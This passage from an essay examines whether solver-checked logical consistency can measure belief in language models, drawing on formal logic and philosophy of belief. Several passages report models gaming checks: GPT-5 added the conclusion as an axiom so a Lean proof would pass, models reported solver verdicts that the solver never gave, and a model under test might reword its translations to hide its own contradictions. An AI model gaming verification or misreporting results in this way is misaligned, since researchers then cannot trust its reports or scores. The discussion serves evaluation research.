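The set is then consistent, with Percy as an exceptional bird. But this translation can hide contradictions. Suppose the model outputs both "birds fly" and "birds do not fly", and the translator translates both this way. The solver finds them consistent, because both formulas are true if every bird is exceptional. To catch the conflict, the translator must add that at least one bird is not exceptional. In *Know Your Limits*, a study of contracts, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues guard against a similar problem by forbidding their translator to assume that something does not exist.

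### One tower in two cities

In the second example, the model says in one answer that the tower is in Paris and in another that it is in Rome. The formulas In(tower, Paris) and In(tower, Rome) pass as consistent, because the solver again lacks a background rule, here that a thing is in at most one city:

∀x ∀y ∀z (City(y) ∧ City(z) ∧ In(x, y) ∧ In(x, z) → y = z).

The researcher also adds City(Paris) and City(Rome). The solver still finds no contradiction, because it can treat Paris and Rome as two names for one city, like Istanbul and Constantinople. The set becomes contradictory only when the researcher adds the axiom Paris ≠ Rome. The core then has six formulas, two from the model and four from the researcher.

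The axiom needs the condition that y and z are cities. Without it, the axiom would imply that Paris and France are the same place, and a model that correctly said the tower is in both would appear to contradict itself. Even with the condition, the axiom makes "The Danube is in Vienna" and "The Danube is in Budapest" contradictory, although the river flows through both cities. Someone therefore has to decide which things the axiom covers, so that it applies to towers but not to rivers.

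What the solver tests in each case is whether

A ∧ φ(s₁) ∧ φ(s₂) ∧ … ∧ φ(sₙ)

can be true, where φ is the translation and A the axioms. The exception clause removed the contradiction about Percy, and the axioms created the one about the tower, while the model's words stayed the same. The verdict therefore belongs to the model, the translator and the axioms together. A comparison between two models is only meaningful if the same translator and the same axioms serve for both.

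This also affects what to do with a failed test. In the puzzle-solving system that *From Errors to Proofs* (2026) describes, when the verdict is "unsatisfiable", a language model compares the minimal core with the text of the problem and corrects the formulas. That makes sense for a puzzle that should have a solution, but in a measurement of consistency it would bias the score upwards, because only the failures would be rechecked. Passes can be checked too, since a solver can usually return an example situation in which all the formulas hold. *LTLGuard* (2026), which describes a tool for translating technical requirements into temporal logic, treats both these examples and the cores as feedback for improving the translation. An example without any penguins, or one in which Paris is Rome, would show that something is wrong with the formulas.

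### How translation errors add up

A large statement set needs many translations. If each of 50 translations has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64,

or about 64%. To bring it down to 5%, the translator could afford only about one error in a thousand statements.

Many translation errors leave the verdict unchanged, and the rest can change it in different directions. Leaving out a statement can only hide a contradiction, because removing a formula never makes a consistent set contradictory. An invented axiom can only create one, while a dropped "not" or a reversed "if" can do either. The risk from random errors also depends on the set. A real contradiction among three statements remains if all three are translated correctly, which happens 94% of the time at the same error rate. In a consistent set of 50 statements,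 an error in any statement could create a false contradiction.

The assumption of independence is optimistic, because translators tend to repeat their mistakes. A translator that writes "Birds fly" as a universal rule will probably do the same with "Dogs bark" and "Swans are white". A set full of generics like these might fail almost every time, while a set about the locations of buildings might contain no errors of this kind. The average error rate in one subject is therefore a poor guide to the error rate in another.

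### How faithful the translations are

A sentence that seems clear can have several formalisations. Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty*, sampled translations of "Everyone who studies math or physics and works hard will succeed" and got different logical structures. "Works hard" may apply to both groups of students or only to those who study physics. If a model's outputs include this sentence and the statement that Ann studied maths, was lazy and failed, they are consistent on the first reading and contradictory on the second.

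Ganguly and colleagues then had five models answer reasoning questions both directly in text and by writing formulas for a solver. Using formulas raised accuracy by as much as 34.8% on ProofWriter, a data set whose questions closely resemble symbolic logic, and lowered it by as much as 44.5% on FOLIO, another data set of logic problems in English. Common measures of a model's uncertainty, such as the entropy of its token probabilities, failed to identify the mistakes. A combination of several signals, including how much the formulas varied across repeated samples, worked better. When the models abstained on the cases that this combination marked as doubtful, error rates fell by between 14% and 100%, depending on the task. Newer models have overtaken those in the study, which included o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the study suggests a precaution that researchers can take, which is to translate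 each set of statements several times and report how often the verdict changes.

A formula can also be well formed but misstate the English. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems in English, 203 of them from FOLIO. The models had to translate the premises and conclusion into the language of Lean 4, a program that checks proofs, and then prove or refute the conclusion. Lean guarantees that a proof follows from its axioms, but not that the axioms match the English. Kim and colleagues tested whether the models would exploit this gap by choosing an unfaithful translation that made the proof work.

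When the models did the translation and the proof together, Lean accepted 87–99% of their output, and Kim and colleagues found no evidence of systematic cheating. The models usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof, even after a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. More unfaithful work appeared when the translation was fixed before the proof began. GPT-5 added axioms at the proof stage in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases that Kim and colleagues analysed, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. Comparing the two stages exposes such additions. DeepSeek-R1 rarely added axioms, but it mistranslated some premises, and the later checks did not catch these errors.

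In one problem, the premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion was that it won the most in the last summer Olympics. The proof needs another rule linking Tokyo to those Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 instead translated the premise as a statement about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. In another problem, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. The language model that Kim and colleagues used as a judge missed both errors. A solver would have missed them too, because the formulas were consistent in each case.

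Wang and colleagues studied the unstated assumptions in texts. They used sentence pairs from a data set of real confidentiality agreements, in which earlier annotators had marked whether a clause entails a second statement, contradicts it or is neutral. They then relabelled several hundred pairs by a strict rule, under which a clause contradicts a statement only if the two cannot both be true on the wording alone. This changed 71 entailments and 18 contradictions to neutral. In one example, a clause covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed or recorded". Strictly, the conclusion that spoken information may be confidential follows only with the extra premise that speaking is a way of disclosing. Two annotators agreed on only 81% of the labels, and most of their disagreements were about whether a conclusion needed an extra assumption.

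Five models then translated the contracts, with instructions to write down the assumptions the context required. They often left out what was needed and added things the text did not support. For a clause about returning materials on request, they added permissions, duties and survival clauses that were not in it. When the solver decided the answers, accuracy ranged from 42.1% for Llama 3.1 8B to 74.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Wang and colleagues call these solver results preliminary, because much of the code needed correction before it would run. The later abstract of *Know Your Limits* identifies the main problem as the lack of a clear boundary between valid inference and unjustified assumption. The axiom about cities lies on that boundary. Nearly everyone would accept it for towers, but a researcher free to add any plausible axiom can produce a contradiction in almost any set of statements.

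A round-trip test checks a translation without a correct answer to compare it with. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) had a model translate a sentence into a formula, the formula back into English, and the new English into a second formula. A solver then tested whether the two formulas were equivalent, meaning that no situation makes one true and the other false. They applied this test to 227 rules from the Texas traffic and wildlife codes, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. As an independent check, a smaller language model compared each original rule with its English reconstruction. By this measure, even after repairs, the meaning of rules that failed the solver's test changed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as that of rules that passed.

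Amrollahi and colleagues stress that a translation can pass the test and still be unfaithful, because both formulas may contain the same mistake. "Birds fly" can become a universal rule, be translated back as "All birds fly", and then become the same universal rule again. The two formulas match, but Percy still causes a contradiction. A failure does not always mean the first formula is wrong, since the error may lie in the translation back into English. The test is better at finding careless or unstable translations than stable misreadings.

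### Who should do the translating

The model under test is often the most convenient translator, and Salla and colleagues' system uses it. Their format limits the model to affirming the statement in question, denying it or doing neither. When translating free text, the model has much more freedom and can remove its own contradictions without intending to deceive. If it has said that the tower is in Paris and also that it is in Rome, it may translate the second statement as one about a different tower. Language models learn to produce coherent text, and when one sees both statements together, a reading on which they agree may be the more probable continuation. The model can also repeat the confusion behind a contradiction when it translates. If it fails to recognise that two descriptions refer to the same person, it will probably give that person two names.

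Training makes the problem worse if the reward depends on the solver's verdict. A model can then earn the reward by changing either its statements or their translations, and changing the translations may be easier. Kim and colleagues' result was mostly reassuring, but it came from testing models on writing proofs, so it may not hold for a model after long training on a consistency score.

A partial remedy is to fix the vocabulary first and then translate each statement without access to the others. Amrollahi and colleagues did this by including the same list of legal concepts in each request to the model and nothing from earlier requests. A translator that sees one sentence at a time cannot adjust its translation to fit the rest, but it may misread sentences whose meaning depends on what came before.

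An independent translator model can't see the first model's conversation unless the researcher supplies it, and isn't rewarded for making the first model look consistent. The two may still share habits, such as turning "Birds fly" into a universal rule, because developers train most models on similar texts. Independence also doesn't make up for poor judgement. The round-trip study based its repairs on a diagnosis of which step had failed. GPT-5.2 was unreliable at diagnosing its own translations, and the repairs improved when Claude took over only the diagnosis. But Claude also did well with its own translations, so the gain may have come from its better judgement rather than its independence.

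A judge model does better with narrow questions. Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, note that one argument can have many valid formalisations, so comparing a translation with a single reference would mark correct alternatives as wrong. Their judge checks, among other things, whether every symbol in the formulas corresponds to something in the text and whether every key claim in the text appears in the formulas. The first check would catch the invented contract duties, and the second would catch omissions. On a benchmark of formalised mathematics, several narrow judgements led to better repairs than one overall judgement. Neither check would reliably catch the translation of "Birds fly" as a universal rule, because every word still has a matching symbol.

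Some errors will therefore show up only in a human audit, which should cover a random sample of translations and hide the solver's verdict from the auditors. The sample needs to be large. If auditors find no errors in 150 translations, the true error rate could still be about 2% at the usual 95% confidence, and at that rate a set of 50 has a 64% chance of containing an error. To show that the rate is no higher than one in a thousand, they would have to check about 3,000 translations and find no errors. Checking every statement in a reported core takes less work, but it examines only the failures. The disagreements among Wang and colleagues' annotators also suggest that some sentences have no single correct translation. For those, the result should include the verdict under each reading.

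The researcher must also run the solver directly instead of asking a model what it would return. Wang and colleagues had models classify contract clauses by running a solver on the formulas, and then ran the solver themselves. In 15.3% to 52.5% of cases, depending on the model, the model had reported a definite result but the solver returned "neutral". Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering". Qwen2.5-72B had the highest rate, which falls to 28.6% when invalid inputs are excluded.

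### What a solver can decide

Even with perfect translations, some sets of statements are too hard for current solvers to check. In propositional logic, the simplest kind, each basic claim is either true or false, and formulas combine claims with "and", "or" and "not". Fifty basic claims allow 2⁵⁰ combinations of truth and falsity, more than a quadrillion. Finding a combination that makes all the formulas true is an NP-complete problem. A program can check a proposed combination quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. Practical cases are often much easier than the worst ones. The solver answered all of Amrollahi and colleagues' queries in under a second, though each query concerned only one legal rule.

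The rules about birds and cities need first-order logic, which adds "every" and "some". Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every set of first-order formulas, whether it is consistent. A contradictory set always has a finite proof of the contradiction, so a systematic search will eventually find one, but the search may go on for ever if the set is consistent. This is a problem for the consistency proxy because a solver cannot always confirm consistency, the result that counts in a model's favour. When a solver runs out of time, the researcher should report the set as undecided, not as a pass.

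Salla and colleagues avoid the problem by using restricted languages in which a solver can always reach an answer. One method is to fix a finite list of things and replace each general rule with its instances. If the list includes Percy and two other penguins, "penguins do not fly" becomes three formulas, one for each bird. The number of instances grows quickly with the number of variables. The rule that a thing inside a place is also inside whatever contains that place has three variables, so with 100 names it has a million instances. The restriction is harmless for timetables and access policies, but statements about all numbers or all possible people may not fit.

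### When one contradiction implies everything

In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement, a result called explosion. Suppose a model states both that the tower is in Paris and that it is not. The first statement implies that the tower is in Paris or the moon is made of cheese, since an "or" statement is true if either part is. The second statement rules out the tower being in Paris, so it follows that the moon is made of cheese. Kim and colleagues found the same effect in their test material, where the models proved both the conclusion and its negation for some FOLIO problems. In seven of these problems, the premises contradicted each other.

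Because of explosion, a yes-or-no verdict on consistency is useless for large sets of statements. Presumably all people would fail such a test, and a model with one contradiction in a thousand statements gets the same verdict as a model that contradicts itself on every subject. After the first contradiction, no further statement can change the result.

Salla and colleagues report the revision cost, which is the average minimum number of answers that must change to restore consistency. In the penguin example, the revision cost is one. This measure distinguishes a single error from widespread errors, but it doesn't identify the mistaken statement, since dropping any one of the four would make the rest consistent.

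Another response is to change the logic. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, build on a system that the logician Nuel Belnap designed to help computers reason sensibly with information from unreliable sources. In his system, a computer may have been told that a claim is true, that it is false, both or neither. Allen and colleagues ask a language model to verify each simple claim and, in a separate request, to refute it, then pair the two results. They repeat each request, take the majority answer and store it so that it stays fixed during the reasoning. The formal theory also has a value for a missing answer, but no answers were missing in their experiments.

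They tested this on 400 question-and-answer pairs from GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, and 400 from SimpleQA, a set of short factual ones. Half of the answers in each set were correct. The results for the three larger models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, all since superseded) were as follows.

| Verified? | Refuted? | Value | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
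| Yes | No | True | 21.1% | 22.8% |
| No | Yes | False | 37.8% | 35.7% |
| Yes | Yes | Both | 30.1% | 31.0% |
| No | No | Neither | 11.0% | 10.6% |

The models contradicted themselves on about 30% of the claims, both verifying and refuting them. They judged only about 59% of the claims simply true or simply false, but they were more accurate on these than when they had to give a single verdict on every claim.

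The logic keeps these conflicts from spreading. Negation swaps the two members of a pair, so if "The tower is in Paris" has the value "both", its negation does too, and a reasoner may use either. "The tower is in Paris or the moon is made of cheese" is also verified, because its first part is. But the first part is verified as well as refuted, so a reasoner can no longer rule it out and conclude that the moon is made of cheese.

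Allen and colleagues (2026) later built a working reasoner and tried it on 228 statements about the safety of medicines, from which it inferred 712 more. After each inference, the program prompted a language model to verify and refute the new claim. It found 92 conflicts, over inferences such as that opioids are not addictive and that beta-blockers are safe for people with asthma, but the whole collection still counted as satisfiable.

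In this logic, therefore, a set of statements can be satisfiable even if they cannot all be true together, so a pass does not show the consistency that the proxy needs. The method instead identifies and counts the claims that a model will both support and reject. Many of the 92 conflicts were between the model and the rules in the collection, not between two of the model's own earlier assertions.

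The two requests may also create some of the disagreement that they detect. A model that tends to do whatever it is asked would verify a claim on one request and refute it on the next, even if it had no settled view. Allen and colleagues instead treat the value "both" as a sign of real inconsistency in what the model has learned. In one set of tests on SimpleQA, GPT models gave both answers for 59.0% of claims and Claude models for 19.6%. The gap could reflect differences in knowledge or in readiness to comply, and the pairs of answers alone are not enough to separate the two.

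## How much consistency belief requires

Using consistency to measure belief assumes that a believer's beliefs largely cohere. If a solver finds that a model has contradicted itself, this counts against the model's having beliefs only if believers rarely contradict themselves. But people forget things, change their minds and hold opinions they have never compared, so the assumption can be true only if it requires less than perfect consistency. How much less depends partly on what we mean by coherence.

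### Four demands

Coherence includes at least four demands on what someone says or believes.

- Do not hold a statement together with its negation. Someone who says that Mercury is the planet nearest the Sun, and also that it is not, breaks this rule.
- Do not hold statements that cannot all be true together. Any two of "Anna is taller than Ben", "Ben is taller than Carl" and "Carl is taller than Anna" can be true, but all three cannot.
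- Accept plain consequences. Someone who accepts that all mammals have lungs and that whales are mammals should accept that whales have lungs.
- Give the same verdict when the wording changes. Someone who answers yes to "Did Marie Curie win two Nobel Prizes?" should also answer yes to "Does Marie Curie have two Nobel Prizes to her name?"

A solver tests for joint contradictions, including a statement held with its negation. It does not test whether a speaker accepts the consequences of her statements or answers the same way when a question is reworded. A speaker who answers "I don't know" when asked whether whales have lungs has not contradicted herself, though we may doubt that she understood what she accepted. The solver detects conflicting answers about Curie's prizes only if the translator gives both questions the same formula. To cover these cases, a researcher has to ask the model more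 questions, some about the consequences of its answers and some that reword earlier questions.

### Why interpretation needs coherence

Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter can observe which sentences the speaker holds true, and in what circumstances. But the speaker holds a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what she believes, so the interpreter must work out both at once. If she could believe anything, any translation would fit. The interpreter can make progress only by assuming that she is mostly right and mostly consistent, and looking for a translation that makes her so. Davidson thought we have no choice about this assumption, which philosophers call charity. If we could not interpret someone this way, we would have no reason to say she had beliefs.

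He also argued that a belief gets its content from its relations to other beliefs. Suppose someone says that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, but also that the tower is a kind of soup and that Paris is a number. We would no longer know what her first sentence was about, so we would hardly credit her with one true belief about the tower and two odd ones.

In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis asked how the physical facts about a man called Karl settle what Karl believes, wants and means. He proposed that the beliefs and desires we attribute to Karl should give him good reasons for what he does, and that Karl should believe roughly what we would have come to believe with his evidence and training. Karl may therefore be wrong wherever we would have been wrong in his place. But if the beliefs we attribute to him supported every action equally, they would not explain why he did one thing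 rather than another.

These arguments are strongest on an interpretationist account of belief. A defender of the representational account can reply that an internal state may stand for a proposition even if nobody could interpret the system that has it. The arguments also show only that beliefs must be largely consistent. Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, objects that Davidson sometimes requires more consistency than that. Davidson wrote that attributing beliefs commits us to finding "a large degree of rationality and consistency", but he also doubted that anything could convince us that a man preferred a to b, b to c and c to a at the same time. Cherniak replies that people often speak and act in ways that such preferences explain best.

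### Minimal rationality

Cherniak rejects two theories of belief and places his own between them. According to the assent theory, an agent believes all and only the statements he would affirm. This theory requires no consistency, and attributing a belief under it lets us predict almost nothing about what the agent will do, except what he will affirm. According to ideal theories, an agent eliminates every inconsistency and draws every useful conclusion, which no human can do. For example, mathematicians who accept the axioms of arithmetic do not know whether Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, follows from them, and nobody denies that they accept the axioms. Cherniak's minimal condition is that the agent would eliminate some, though not necessarily all, of the inconsistencies that might arise among his beliefs.

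He defends this minimum by arguing that predicting people's actions depends on it. In one Sherlock Holmes story, Holmes wants to find a photograph that his opponent has hidden. He has Watson throw a smoke bomb and shout "fire", and she runs to the hiding place because she wants to keep the photograph and believes that fire would destroy it. If she were just as likely to act on a belief that fire is harmless, Holmes could not predict what she would do. He still couldn't if the only requirement were that she never believe both a statement and its negation, because she could believe that there is a fire, that any fire will destroy the photograph, and that the photograph will survive.

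Cherniak's condition concerns what an agent would do about an inconsistency, so counting contradictions does not test it directly. A researcher could show a model two of its conflicting statements and see whether it withdraws one and sticks to the correction. Because some models might withdraw a statement after any criticism, the test needs a control in which the researcher claims that two compatible statements conflict.

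Daniel Dennett had asked what could guide the choice of any standard below perfection. Cherniak answers that the particular thinker's psychology does, because it determines which inferences are easy for her and which beliefs she is likely to have in mind together. If she has in mind both that her trumpet playing angers the landlord and that she is playing the trumpet now, she can hardly miss the conclusion that she is angering the landlord, but she may well miss it if the two thoughts never occur to her at the same time. For a language model, the nearest equivalent may be to have both statements in the text of one conversation. Contradictions within a conversation would then count more heavily than contradictions between conversations. Inferences that are easy for people may not be easy for a model, so a standard for models needs separate evidence about which inferences are easy for them.

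In 1981 Cherniak left open whether every believer must be able to make some very simple inferences, such as concluding q from p and "if p then q". *The Universality of Logic* defends the view that all rational creatures share some logical abilities, whatever else they find difficult. If the ability to infer q from p and "if p then q" is one of them, then on this view a system that lacked it would not be a rational creature, however well it did on harder tasks.

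### The cost of checking

Cherniak later calculated what a complete consistency check would cost. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports the result for 140 logically independent beliefs. A truth table lists every combination of truth and falsity, and for 140 independent claims it has

2¹⁴⁰ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁴²

rows. An extremely fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to check them all. The encyclopedia describes these as pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs, which a patient person could work through. Checking pairs would not be enough anyway, since it would miss the contradiction about Anna, Ben and Carl.

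The calculation is less decisive because solvers can often check consistency without going through every row of the truth table. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, people need the same kind of check to schedule a conference or design a circuit board. But checking consistency is still NP-complete, so Cherniak's general point still holds.

A person can also be consistent without checking. True beliefs are consistent with each other, so someone who forms few beliefs, and only on excellent evidence, might meet the ideal with little effort. Cherniak makes an exception for such extremely cautious believers, but most people are not that cautious.

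Some philosophers defend perfect consistency as an idealisation. Just as physicists begin with models that leave out friction, a theory of rationality might begin with thinkers who have unlimited memory and time, then judge people by how closely they approach that ideal. Even if this is right, the ideal is a standard for reasoning well, and people who fall far short of it still have beliefs. The consistency proxy depends instead on how consistent a system must be to have beliefs at all.

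### Fragmented belief

Lewis described an inconsistency in his own beliefs in "Logic for Equivocators" (1982). He had believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He explained that his beliefs had been in fragments, each consistent, and that different fragments guided him in different situations. Once he put the fragments together, he changed his mind about the directions.

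Robert Stalnaker used the same idea to explain why people miss consequences of what they believe, since the two premises of an inference may belong to different fragments. Andy Egan argued in 2008 that fragmentation can be useful because our ways of forming beliefs are unreliable, and a single mistake could spread through the whole system if every new belief immediately affected all the others. Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, argues that we cannot properly understand how rational a person's actions are without a theory of her memory, including the trade-offs of dividing beliefs into compartments.

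If beliefs come in fragments, the consistency proxy should assume that they cohere within each fragment. Suppose a model says that a town was founded in 1230 whenever the subject is trade and in 1250 whenever the subject is architecture, and rewording the question changes neither answer. This resembles Lewis's mistake about the street. If the date instead changes each time a researcher repeats the same question, neither date belongs to a fragment.

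We could excuse any contradiction by assigning each answer to its own fragment of the model's beliefs, so a claim of fragmentation should come with a prediction. If the model has one fragment for trade and another for architecture, a researcher should be able to predict which date it will give in answer to a new question about the town.

### The preface paradox

Lewis could correct his mistake as soon as he noticed it, but the inconsistency in David Makinson's preface paradox (1965) remains after careful thought. An author believes every claim in her book because she has checked each one. She also knows that long books nearly always contain errors, so she writes in the preface that at least one of her claims is false. The preface and the claims cannot all be true, but she seems to have good reason to believe each of them.

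Suppose that the book makes 100 independent claims and that her credence in each is 0.99. Her credence that all of them are true should be

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

so her credence that at least one is false should be about 0.63. If a credence above one half is enough for belief, she believes each claim and also believes that one of them is false. Someone might object that 0.63 is too low for belief, but a longer book removes the objection. With 459 claims, she should be 99% sure that there is an error, which is as sure as she is of any single claim.

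A solver given the 100 claims and the preface will report a contradiction. Dropping any one of the 101 statements would restore consistency, but the author has no good reason to drop any particular one.

Credences ease the paradox because the author's can obey the laws of probability even though her statements cannot all be true. If n statements cannot all be true, at least one of them is false in every possible situation, so the expected number of false statements is at least 1. That expected number is the sum of her doubts about the individual statements. Coherence therefore requires

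(1 − cr(s₁)) + (1 − cr(s₂)) + … + (1 − cr(sₙ)) ≥ 1,

where cr(s) is her credence in s. The author has a doubt of 0.01 about each of the 100 claims and 0.37 about the preface, which makes 1.37, so she meets this condition. Someone who holds each of the statements about Anna, Ben and Carl at 0.99 has a total doubt of only 0.03 and does not.

If a person is equally confident of all n statements in a minimal core, the highest coherent credence in each is 1 − 1/n. This is one half for a statement and its negation, two-thirds for three statements like those about Anna, Ben and Carl, and slightly over 0.99 for 101 statements. The size of a minimal core therefore helps to show how serious a contradiction is. Something is wrong if a model is confident of three statements that form a core, but a sensible believer could be confident of each statement in a core of a hundred. Background axioms that are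 certain should not count towards the size, because they add no doubt.

The paradox is also a reason not to require people to accept every plain consequence of their beliefs. The 100 claims together imply that the whole book is correct, but the author is right not to believe that. Chatbots often come with a warning that they make mistakes. If a translator turned this warning into "at least one of these statements is false", any set of statements that included it would be contradictory, however good the other statements were.

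### The Minimal Assent Connection

To apply these rules to a language model, a researcher needs its credences. A person can be offered a choice between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true, and if they choose the first, they presumably think P is more likely. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* notes that this is difficult with a model, which cannot collect the dollar and may not care about money.

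Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, use the model's own token probabilities instead. They ask "Is it the case that p?" and look at how likely the model is to assent. The assent probability, as(p), is the total probability of all responses that affirm p, such as "yes", "sure" or "I couldn't agree more". The dissent probability, ds(p), is the total for responses that deny it, such as "no" or "never". The Minimal Assent Connection then gives the model's credence as

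cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

The division leaves out responses that neither affirm nor deny p, such as a refusal to discuss the subject.

Suppose p is the claim that a certain bridge opened before 1900. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.54 and other affirmations 0.06, so as(p) is 0.60. It gives "no" 0.12 and other denials 0.03, so ds(p) is 0.15. The remaining 0.25 goes to evasive answers. The credence is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80. Hofweber and colleagues suggest that counting only "yes" and "no" may be close enough in practice. Here that gives 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.12), or about 0.82.

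Under this definition, a model's credences can be incoherent. Suppose the researcher also asks whether it is true that the bridge did not open before 1900, and the model assents with probability 0.30 and dissents with probability 0.45. Its credence in the negation is 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40. Added to its credence of 0.80 in the original claim, this gives 1.20, although the laws of probability require the two to sum to 1. Hofweber and colleagues count such a result against the model's rationality and not against their definition. They also exclude responses like "I am quite sure that p" from the count, so that a researcher can check separately whether the confidence a model expresses matches its credence.

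The formula measures revealed belief, meaning belief as it appears in answers to questions. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that it fails for a model that can lie. Suppose a shop's chatbot orders extra stock for a sale next week but is instructed to tell customers that there won't be one. If it answers "no" with probability 0.98 and "yes" with probability 0.02 when asked whether there will be a sale, its measured credence in the sale is 0.02, even though its orders suggest that it expects the sale to happen.

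Even for an honest model, the formula has the weakness that Cherniak found in the assent theory, because it connects belief only with answers. Hofweber and colleagues say that a stronger belief is harder to give up given new evidence, but a high cr(p) does not guarantee this, so a researcher would have to test it separately. Like the model's other probabilities, cr(p) also depends on the wording of the question and on any reasoning before the answer.

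### Whether coherence norms apply to language models

In a paper they revised in November 2025, Hofweber and colleagues argue that a purely pre-trained language model is arational, while a model that developers have tuned for truthfulness can be rational or irrational. They call something arational if norms of rationality do not apply to it, as with a toaster. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, because the norms apply to her and she fails to meet them.

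They start from the idea that a false belief is defective. Falsely believing that you are the head chef at a French restaurant is a mistake in a way that imagining it is not. They argue that a pre-trained model's internal states are for predicting text. The model may build an accurate picture of the world, but only as a means to prediction, and a simpler, false picture would be better if it predicted the text more efficiently. The model's states are therefore not defective just because they are false, so they are not beliefs. We also shouldn't expect them to be consistent, because the texts they model contradict one another, whereas the world that people learn from contains no contradictions.

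If raters reward truthful answers during fine-tuning, the states that produce those answers acquire the function of being true. Contradictory states cannot all fulfil that function, because at least one must be false. Hofweber and colleagues think that connecting a model to a camera, or pre-training it on text that developers selected for its truth, could have a similar effect.

For credences, they rely on a result James Joyce proved in 1998. The result uses a measure of inaccuracy such as the Brier score, which adds up the squared difference between each credence and the truth, counting a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0. The scores for the bridge are as follows.

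| Credence in p | Credence in not-p | Score if p is true | Score if p is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

The coherent credences in the second row are closer to the truth whether or not the bridge opened before 1900. Joyce showed that for any credences that break the laws of probability, there are coherent credences that are more accurate in every possible situation, and that no credences are more accurate than coherent ones in every possible situation. A system that aims at accuracy therefore has a reason to avoid incoherent credences even when it does not know which propositions are true.

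The most doubtful part of the argument is its appeal to what internal states are for. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein object to inferring how a trained system works from the goal of its training. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but it also gave us, as a by-product, minds that track the truth, at least in some domains. If the process that shaped a state fixed its only standard of correctness, human beliefs would be for reproduction, and there would be nothing wrong with a false belief that led to more children. Hofweber and colleagues could reply that human beliefs help us survive by being true, so truth became part of their function. But some states of a pre-trained model may help it predict text by being true, in which case the same reply would apply to them.

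It is also unclear whether fine-tuning gives a model's states the right function. Raters can judge whether an answer is true only by their own beliefs, as Hofweber and colleagues concede, and they may also reward answers for being helpful or concise. The resulting states might therefore have the function of pleasing raters.

Another difficulty is that functions depend on history. Hofweber and colleagues hold that training on text selected for its truth can make a model's states beliefs, while training on text that merely happens to be true cannot. If two developers used the same text, the first because it is true and the second because it is cheap, and ended up with identical weights, their models would assign the same probability to every answer, including every contradiction. No consistency test could distinguish the two models, even though the first could be irrational and the second would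 be arational.

The contrast between a coherent world and incoherent text is also not entirely clear, because a description of texts that disagree can itself be consistent, as in "Some historians say that Peary reached the Pole and others deny it." A model could represent this disagreement without contradiction and still produce one side's claim in one conversation and the other side's in the next. Its statements would then conflict although its internal states did not, and it would be a mistake to treat the statements as expressions of belief.

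Hofweber and colleagues point out that a fine-tuned model may contradict itself because it fails to be rational or because it reproduces contradictions in its pre-training text. To tell these causes apart, they propose pre-training models on text whose incoherence the researchers control.

Hofweber and colleagues also argue that norms for revising beliefs, such as Bayes' theorem, do not yet apply to language models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a model. This argument is less convincing for an instance in the middle of a conversation. They count what people learn by communicating with each other as evidence, and an article that a user pastes in seems to be evidence in much the same way.

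### A core of consistency

Chalmers considers the objection that language models are too unstable to interpret. He replies that a core of consistency is enough for interpretation to begin, and that a model can lack quasi-beliefs in the areas where it is too inconsistent. An interpretationist could say the same about beliefs. Chalmers's reply resembles Cherniak's minimal condition, except that it applies to each area separately.

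One could set a consistency threshold for each subject, which the model meets if attributing a belief to it helps predict what it does. Suppose a researcher asks where the Eiffel Tower is in 20 different wordings and the model answers "Paris" every time. Attributing the belief that the tower is in Paris then predicts the model's next answer well. If the model gives one date for an obscure treaty 11 times and another date 9 times, attributing a belief in the first date predicts its next answer little better than tossing a coin. The predictions should also cover other questions that depend on the tower's location, such as which airport a visitor should use, because otherwise the test will only show that the model repeats itself.

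There is no obvious percentage of consistent answers at which belief begins. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* treats coherence as one of several criteria that an internal representation can meet to varying degrees, and holds that the better it meets them, the more helpful it is to think of it as a belief. The limits of a model's consistency may also be hard to find. A model that gives the same answer to 20 wordings of a question might give a different one when the question appears in a poem or code, so a researcher has to vary the setting as well as the wording before relying on the claim that the model has the belief.

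A local threshold also changes what a failed test means. People would presumably fail a test that required a large set of their statements to be true together, so p(C | B) in the evidential version of the proxy would be close to zero for such a test, and a model's failure would be almost no evidence that it lacks beliefs. Conflicting answers to one simple question within a single conversation, with no new evidence in between, would be a better reason to doubt that the model had a belief on the matter.

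## Why a model's statements conflict and when they agree

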